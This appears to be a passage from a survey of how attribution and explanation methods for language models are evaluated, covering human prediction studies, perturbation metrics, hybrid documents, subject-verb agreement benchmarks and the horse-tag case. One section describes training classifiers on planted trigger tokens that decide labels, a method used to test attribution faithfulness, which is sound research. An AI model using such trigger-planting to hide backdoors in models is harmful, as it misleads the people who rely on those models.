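In experiments that ask people to predict a text model's outputs, explanations have mostly produced small gains. Hase and Bansal collected more than 2,100 responses on five explanation methods. LIME helped people predict the outputs of a model that classified tabular data. For the text model, no method clearly improved predictions on both original inputs (forward simulation) and edited ones (counterfactual simulation). People's ratings of an explanation's quality also did not predict how much it helped them with edited inputs.

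Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, found a sharper conflict between ratings and performance. Participants predicted whether a detector would classify a text as machine-written, before and after studying explanations. Those who studied LIME explanations did 13% worse afterwards, a significant drop, but gave LIME higher usefulness ratings than SHAP or Anchor received. The gains with SHAP and Anchor were not significant.

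Language models' written explanations of their own answers have a similar effect on confidence. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a related one. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail in the explanation. For example, one person reasoned that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

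Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage, given their answer to a first. GPT-5-mini always received the passage and, in some conditions, an explanation of the first answer. A method that perturbs the input produced the attributions, and a template turned them into sentences, such as one naming the token that mattered most.

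| Change in correct predictions (percentage points) | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Naming the top token made almost no difference, while naming the top sentence helped a great deal, although the same attribution method chose both. Token attributions can therefore do poorly because a token is too small a unit, even when the method has chosen the right one.

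A good result does not establish faithfulness either. GPT-5-mini gained 24.0 points from reading Llama's reasoning when predicting Llama, and it still gained 18.2 on average, about three quarters as much, when predicting the other two models. Most of the benefit must have come from information about the passage and the questions, which would help in predicting any competent model. Researchers who test an explanation only on the model it came from would credit the explanation with the whole gain.

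It is also doubtful how well a program can stand in for people. Sun trains one model to predict another with and without explanations, and uses the difference in accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations are to people. But in a study with GPT-4, Hong and Roth found that a language model's yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) directly compares a program with people on a counterfactual task. After 16 examples, the program predicted 94.5% of cases correctly with LIME explanations and 52.5% with SHAP. After 15 examples, people predicted 69.4% correctly with LIME and 41.4% with SHAP. Both did better with LIME, but people missed much of the information that the program found in LIME's explanations.

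## Checking attributions by changing the input or planting the answer

How well people can predict a model's behavior from a heat map depends on both how well they interpret the map and whether it is accurate. Perturbation tests don't rely on human judgments. A program changes tokens in the order the attribution ranks them, then scores the attribution by how the model's output changes. Other tests use texts or models where researchers already know which tokens should rank highest.

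### Removing the top tokens

A perturbation test starts with a text the model has already classified. A program ranks the tokens by attribution score, deletes or replaces the highest-ranked ones, runs the model again, and records how far the probability of the original label falls. A large fall suggests that the attribution found tokens the prediction depended on.

Researchers often summarise these falls as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Ju and colleagues write it as

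AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ p(ŷ | xᵢ) − p(ŷ | x̃ᵢ) ]

where N is the number of texts, ŷ is the label the model predicts for text xᵢ, and x̃ᵢ is the same text with the top k% of its tokens altered. A higher AOPC is better. A related measure plots the probability against the number of altered tokens and takes the area under the curve (AUC). There, lower is better, because a good ranking makes the curve drop early.

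In *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues also wanted to know whether the top tokens are enough by themselves. With r for the top tokens of text x, their two measures are

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r alone)

A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. In the model that relies on "film", the logit for "negative" is 0.8. If the logit for "positive" stays at zero, the probability of "negative" is 0.69. Deleting "film" lowers this to 0.57, and deleting "dull" lowers it to 0.62. With one top token, comprehensiveness is therefore 0.12 for the attribution favouring "film" and 0.07 for the one favouring "dull". If the effects of the two words simply add up, their sufficiency scores are 0.07 and 0.12 respectively. The attribution favouring "film" scores better on both measures, and neither requires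 a person to judge how it looks.

The two measures can also disagree. If either "film" or "dull" is enough for a model to produce the full 0.8, an attribution that ranks one of them first scores zero on both measures. Zero is the worst score one would expect for comprehensiveness but the ideal score for sufficiency.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that choosing how many tokens to remove is hard. Like DeYoung and colleagues, they average over several amounts, here the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. In a 600-token review, that means removing 6, 30, 60, 120 and 300 tokens. Suppose one attribution produces falls of 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, and another 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Both rank the important tokens in the top half, but the first ranks them higher, so its average fall is 0.45 and the second's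 is 0.21.

### What the tests say about LRP

Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and scored each method by the area between the two curves. The table gives some of their results for LLaMa 2 on classifying film reviews and predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles.

| | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
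| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients across layers | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.82 | 2.01 |
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |

AttnLRP had the highest score on both tasks. Grad-CAM did worse than random scores on the reviews, where replacing the tokens it ranked lowest did more damage than replacing those it ranked highest. But with BERT on the same kind of film reviews, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP in the removal tests.

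If the best rule differs between models, one option is to run the test on each model and keep the rule that scores best. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* for models that identify a cell's type from its active genes. Two of the models below are language models that read a cell as a list of gene names, with the most active genes first. The third, scGPT, is a Transformer built for gene data. The scores are again areas between the two curves.

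| | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Random scores | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

They used AttnLRP for Pythia and scGPT, and constant attention weights for Gemma2. The two rules' scores differ by only 4% to 15% and have no margins of error, so another sample of cells might reverse some of these choices.

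Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose their LRP rule by perturbation, then used marker genes, which biologists know for many cell types, to study the models. That order matters more than the exact scores. For subtypes of blood cells, the LRP scores matched the known markers more closely when the model's prediction was correct. This pattern would be weaker evidence if they had picked the rule that highlighted the most markers.

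### Choosing the winner by choosing the alteration

Ju and colleagues showed that an experimenter can make any of three attribution methods win a perturbation test. Their model was a BERT classifier for single sentences from film reviews, with 86.4% accuracy. The three methods differ in how they alter a sentence to score a word:

- Leave-one-out deletes the word.
- Marg replaces it with other words, weighting each by the probability that BERT assigns to it in that position.
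- HEDGE keeps the word, or a longer span, and replaces everything else with a padding token. It then measures how far the prediction is from the point where the label would change.

The HEDGE paper tested its method using AOPC with deletion, and the Marg paper used AUC with replacement words drawn from BERT's predictions. Ju and colleagues ran both tests, then swapped the alterations, so that AOPC used replacement and AUC used deletion. Finally, to suit HEDGE, they wrote a version that pads the words an attribution ranks as unimportant.

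| | AOPC, deletion (higher is better) | AUC, deletion (lower) | AOPC, replacement (higher) | AUC, replacement (lower) | AOPC, padding (higher) | AUC, padding (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | **0.526** | 0.378 | 0.666 | 0.935 | 0.896 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 | **0.978** | **0.984** |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | **0.391** | **0.617** | 0.928 | 0.874 |

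AOPC and AUC rank the same method first whenever the test alters words in the same way. Leave-one-out scores best with deletion, Marg with replacement and HEDGE with padding, so each method does best when the test alters words much as the method does. HEDGE scores worst with both deletion and replacement.

Ju and colleagues explain this by treating the perturbation test as an attribution method itself. If the test deletes a single token, the fall in probability is that token's leave-one-out score. They therefore argue that the test measures how similar two attribution methods are, and that researchers should not use it to compare methods because nobody can say which alteration is the faithful one.

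This conclusion is too strong when someone has a particular use in mind. Someone who wants to know what happens when a word is missing should test with deletion, and leave-one-out rightly scores best on that test. Still, the experiment shows that researchers shouldn't call a method the most faithful one without saying how the test altered the text. Sarpong and Commey likewise want researchers to report such choices, including what it means for a feature to be absent.

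An attribution method that resembles the test can still score worse than one that doesn't. When You et al. removed tokens cumulatively from BERT's input, rankings by leave-one-out scores did worse than both LRP variants. LRP does not alter the input, so no alteration favours it by design. A high score for LRP under deletion, replacement and padding would be better evidence than a high score under only one of them. Researchers lose some of this advantage when they use a perturbation test to choose LRP's rules, because that fits the method to one alteration.

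### Broken sentences

Deleting "film" from "The film was dull" leaves "The was dull", so a fall in probability may come from the broken sentence rather than the loss of the word. Zaman and Belinkov consider this the main drawback of deletion tests.

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and use the area between two curves partly to reduce it. Suppose removing any fifth of a review lowers the probability by 0.2 simply because the text is broken, and removing the most important fifth lowers it by a further 0.3. The probability then falls by 0.5 when the most relevant tokens are removed first and by 0.2 when the least relevant are removed first. The difference, 0.3, is the part due to importance. But this works only if all deletions break the text equally. Removing the verbs may well do more damage than removing the adverbs, and a method that happened to rank verbs highly would score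 better because of it.

Replacing a word with a likely alternative keeps the sentence natural but can hide the model's reliance on the original word. For example, changing "The film was dull" to "The film was boring" would probably leave the prediction the same, even if the model had relied entirely on "dull".

Zaman and Belinkov propose using translations, which change every word but leave the sentence intact. They ran multilingual models on English sentence pairs and on their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, and computed attributions for each version. A program matched the words across languages and added up scores where several words correspond to one, as the German "20" and "Uhr" do to "8pm". They correlated the English scores with the matched scores, assuming that a faithful method should give similar scores to the same content in both languages.

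The correlations ranged from almost zero to 0.72 for a version of Gradient × Input. Averaging the numbers for each word, instead of measuring their overall size, reduced the same method's score to 0.06. The test therefore separates methods sharply, but consistent attributions aren't necessarily faithful. A method based on the activations in one layer scored 0.70, nearly the best result, although it doesn't depend on which output it is supposed to explain.

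Inconsistent attributions can also be correct, because a model may use different words in two versions of a sentence. Ju and colleagues showed this with a model that selects about a fifth of the words in a film-review sentence and then classifies the sentence from those words alone, so the words it uses are known. They searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the predicted label but changed the selection. Replacing about 10% of the words was enough to make the model select none of the same words for 31.8% of the sentences, and replacing 20% was enough for 50.5%. A faithful attribution would have to change completely in these cases, so it would score badly on a consistency test. Zaman and Belinkov found lower consistency in languages where the models were less accurate, such as Swahili and Urdu, perhaps partly because the models processed those translations differently.

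### Documents made of other documents

Another way to avoid broken sentences is to use texts in which the location of the important words is known in advance. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) shuffled sentences from many documents and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a network assigns a hybrid document to the topic "electronics", the word with the highest score should come from a sentence in an electronics post. The attribution counts as a hit if it does.

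They used posts from 20 newsgroups and restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, with five kinds of network, none of them a Transformer. They also scored the methods on a grammatical task and against an existing benchmark of 188 newsgroup posts for which a person had listed the relevant words. The table gives the share of hits, from the worst network to the best. LIMSSE, their version of LIME, runs the network on stretches of up to six words.

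| | LRP | LIMSSE | Leave-one-out | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid newsgroup posts | 0.79–0.89 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.54–0.82 | 0.19–0.22 |
| Hybrid Yelp reviews | 0.84–0.92 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.61–0.87 | 0.66–0.70 |
| Words a person listed | 0.72–0.85 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.33–0.80 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Subject of the verb | 0.86–0.91 | 0.62–0.67 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.27 |

LRP did well on all four. Poerner and colleagues recommend LRP and the closely related DeepLIFT as the most consistent methods across tasks and networks.

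The human list and the hybrid documents mostly ranked LRP and LIMSSE above leave-one-out, so the human list was a reasonable guide on topic classification. But the two tests score some faithful attributions differently. The surname Kolstad occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network probably learns it as a sign of that topic. In one post, LRP marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not. If "Kolstad" had the top score, it would count as a miss on the human benchmark but as a hit in the hybrid document test, provided the name came from an electronics post.

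The hybrid test assumes that the network's strongest evidence comes from sentences in documents with the right label. This is true on average, but a positive review can contain a complaint. Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes the absolute scores unreliable, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. They are right if the exceptions affect all methods equally. The test is also coarse. Any word in the right sentences counts as a hit, so the test can't show whether "dull" should outrank "film" when both come from the same review.

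### Verbs that agree with their subjects

The fourth row of the table comes from sentences cut off just before a verb, such as "the link provided by the editor above". The network predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. This depends on the subject, "link", so Poerner and colleagues expected the subject to have the highest score whenever the prediction was right. LIMSSE did poorly because its stretches of six words are often too short to connect a verb with a distant subject, and it tended to highlight any noun of the right number.

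They also tested wrong predictions, which comparisons with human rationales usually leave out. If the network predicts a plural verb for a singular subject, the word with the highest score should at least be a plural noun. LRP met this condition in 52% to 63% of cases, compared with 12% to 13% for a randomly chosen word.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* applies the same idea to about 29,000 sentences and to newer models. Its attributions explain the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms, for correct predictions only. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. ALTI-Logit also divides up the logit but does not pass it back through the feed-forward blocks.

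| | LRP with constant attention weights | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 68.8 | 77.5 | – | 8.0 |
| BERT large | 56.0 | 64.1 | – | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8 | 70.5 | 86.7 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3 | 77.9 | 88.5 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 69.0 | 88.4 | 69.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 74.7 | 88.5 | 61.4 | 24.1 |

The best method depends on the model family, but not on model size within a family. With Llama, AttnLRP found the subject in nearly nine out of ten sentences, but it spread its scores widely. On the smaller Llama model, only 39% of its positive relevance fell on the subject. The rest may be partly error and partly a correct description of the model.

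These benchmarks resemble human rationales because they use grammar to decide which word the network should rely on, and the network may rely on another. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb will be plural, although it is not the subject. In Poerner and colleagues' data, the subject comes directly before the verb in about two thirds of the sentences, so a network that looked only at the previous word would often be right. High accuracy on sentences where a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb makes it much more believable that the network uses the subject. If changing "link" to "links" flipped the prediction, that would confirm that the network depends on the subject of that sentence.

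One metric in *A Close Look* assumes that the subject should have positive relevance and every other token should have zero or negative relevance. Most methods, including the LRP variants that found the subject so often, did worse on this metric than random scores. The paper concludes that the assumption about signs is inadequate, rather than the methods.

When Achtibat and colleagues tested question answering, they made a similar but looser assumption that the highest score would fall on the answer in the passage. For the model Mixtral, this happened 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. They acknowledge that the assumption is not entirely accurate.

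### Teaching a model a shortcut

Researchers can make the assumption much safer by training a model to use particular tokens. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, took datasets of film reviews and of toxic comments and made each about 20% larger with altered examples. To make an altered example, they picked a text at random, inserted special tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, and set the label by a rule about those tokens. They used three rules:

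- One token decides the label: "#0" for one label, "#1" for the other.
- The same tokens decide the label only if a third special token is also in the text.
- Both tokens occur, and their order decides the label.

The rules involving several tokens imitate shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data. Earlier work found that when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT models trained on film reviews rely mostly on the rating, although "3" alone is not very informative. For these rules, Bastings and colleagues also scattered single special tokens through ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the model would not treat every text with a special token as unusual.

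They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts that all contained the shortcut, their BERT models averaged 99.91% accuracy, and the worst reached 99.7%, which shows that they followed the rule. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, no better than guessing, so the other words did not give the label away. In the film-review data, a label set at random contradicts the review about half the time, so a model with nearly perfect accuracy must be following the rule even when the review contradicts it. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models could still do their original task.

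An attribution for such a model should rank the special tokens highest. Bastings and colleagues measured what share of the top-ranked tokens were special, and how far down the ranking the last special token appeared. If the two tokens of an ordered pair rank first and seventh, the share is one half, counting the top two tokens, and the depth is seven. Some of the most popular versions of common methods did badly even with simple shortcuts, while a method that other researchers had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Details such as whether a method starts from the logit or the probability could change the result considerably.

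Bastings and colleagues did not test LRP, but their procedure would work for it without changes. For a single-token shortcut, it would show whether LRP ranks the decisive token above all the others, which readers of a heat map cannot check. It would not test how LRP orders the remaining words, or which token of an ordered pair should rank first. A method might also rank an artificial token with an overwhelming effect correctly and still rank "film" and "dull" wrongly, because their effects are similar in size.

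Researchers who put a rule into the data also need to check that the model has learned it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes and a known network of which genes regulate which. They trained a model to predict how a cell responds when someone alters one gene, and compared its LRP scores with the network. The scores for the genes' own activity matched the network poorly. When they masked those inputs one by one, the changes in the model's output also matched poorly. The mismatch therefore apparently arose because the model did not use these inputs as the simulated biology would suggest, rather than from an error in LRP. The model also had a separate input specifying the altered gene. Both the LRP scores for this input and the effects of removing it matched the network much better.

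### The tag in the horse photographs

People make many of the decisions in these tests. They choose the alteration, write the rule for a shortcut, and decide what a network ought to use in a sentence. Their mistakes can make a method look worse than it is. An earlier agreement benchmark treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. *A Close Look* corrected this, and on GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit's score on a measure of how highly it ranks the subject rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

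People can also look for something strange in heat maps and then test it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier based on Fisher vectors. Both were accurate on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. For some horse photographs, the neural network's LRP heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where there was a small tag naming the photograph's source. The researchers then found that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag and the other categories did not, which nobody had noticed before.

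The heat map was only a reason for suspicion, because the highlighted corner might have been an artifact of LRP. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore cut the tag out of horse photographs. The older classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the neural network's hardly changed. They also pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the older classifier had correctly labelled a car, and the classifier then labelled it a horse.

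These interventions confirm what the heat map suggested about the tag, and would have done so even if the idea had come from a guess. They do not validate the scores of individual pixels, or LRP on other images. Someone who sees strong colour on "film" can likewise replace "film" with "movie" in a few hundred reviews and count how often the label changes. The new sentences are as natural as the old ones, whereas deleting the word can leave ungrammatical sentences such as "The was dull".

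People who search heat maps by eye follow up only what strikes them as odd. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heat maps for all 20 categories without noticing that their neural network had its own shortcut. The network needed square images, so they had padded the edges of the photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. They discovered the shortcut only when a program grouped heat maps with similar patterns, and one group of aeroplane images had its relevance along the borders. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.
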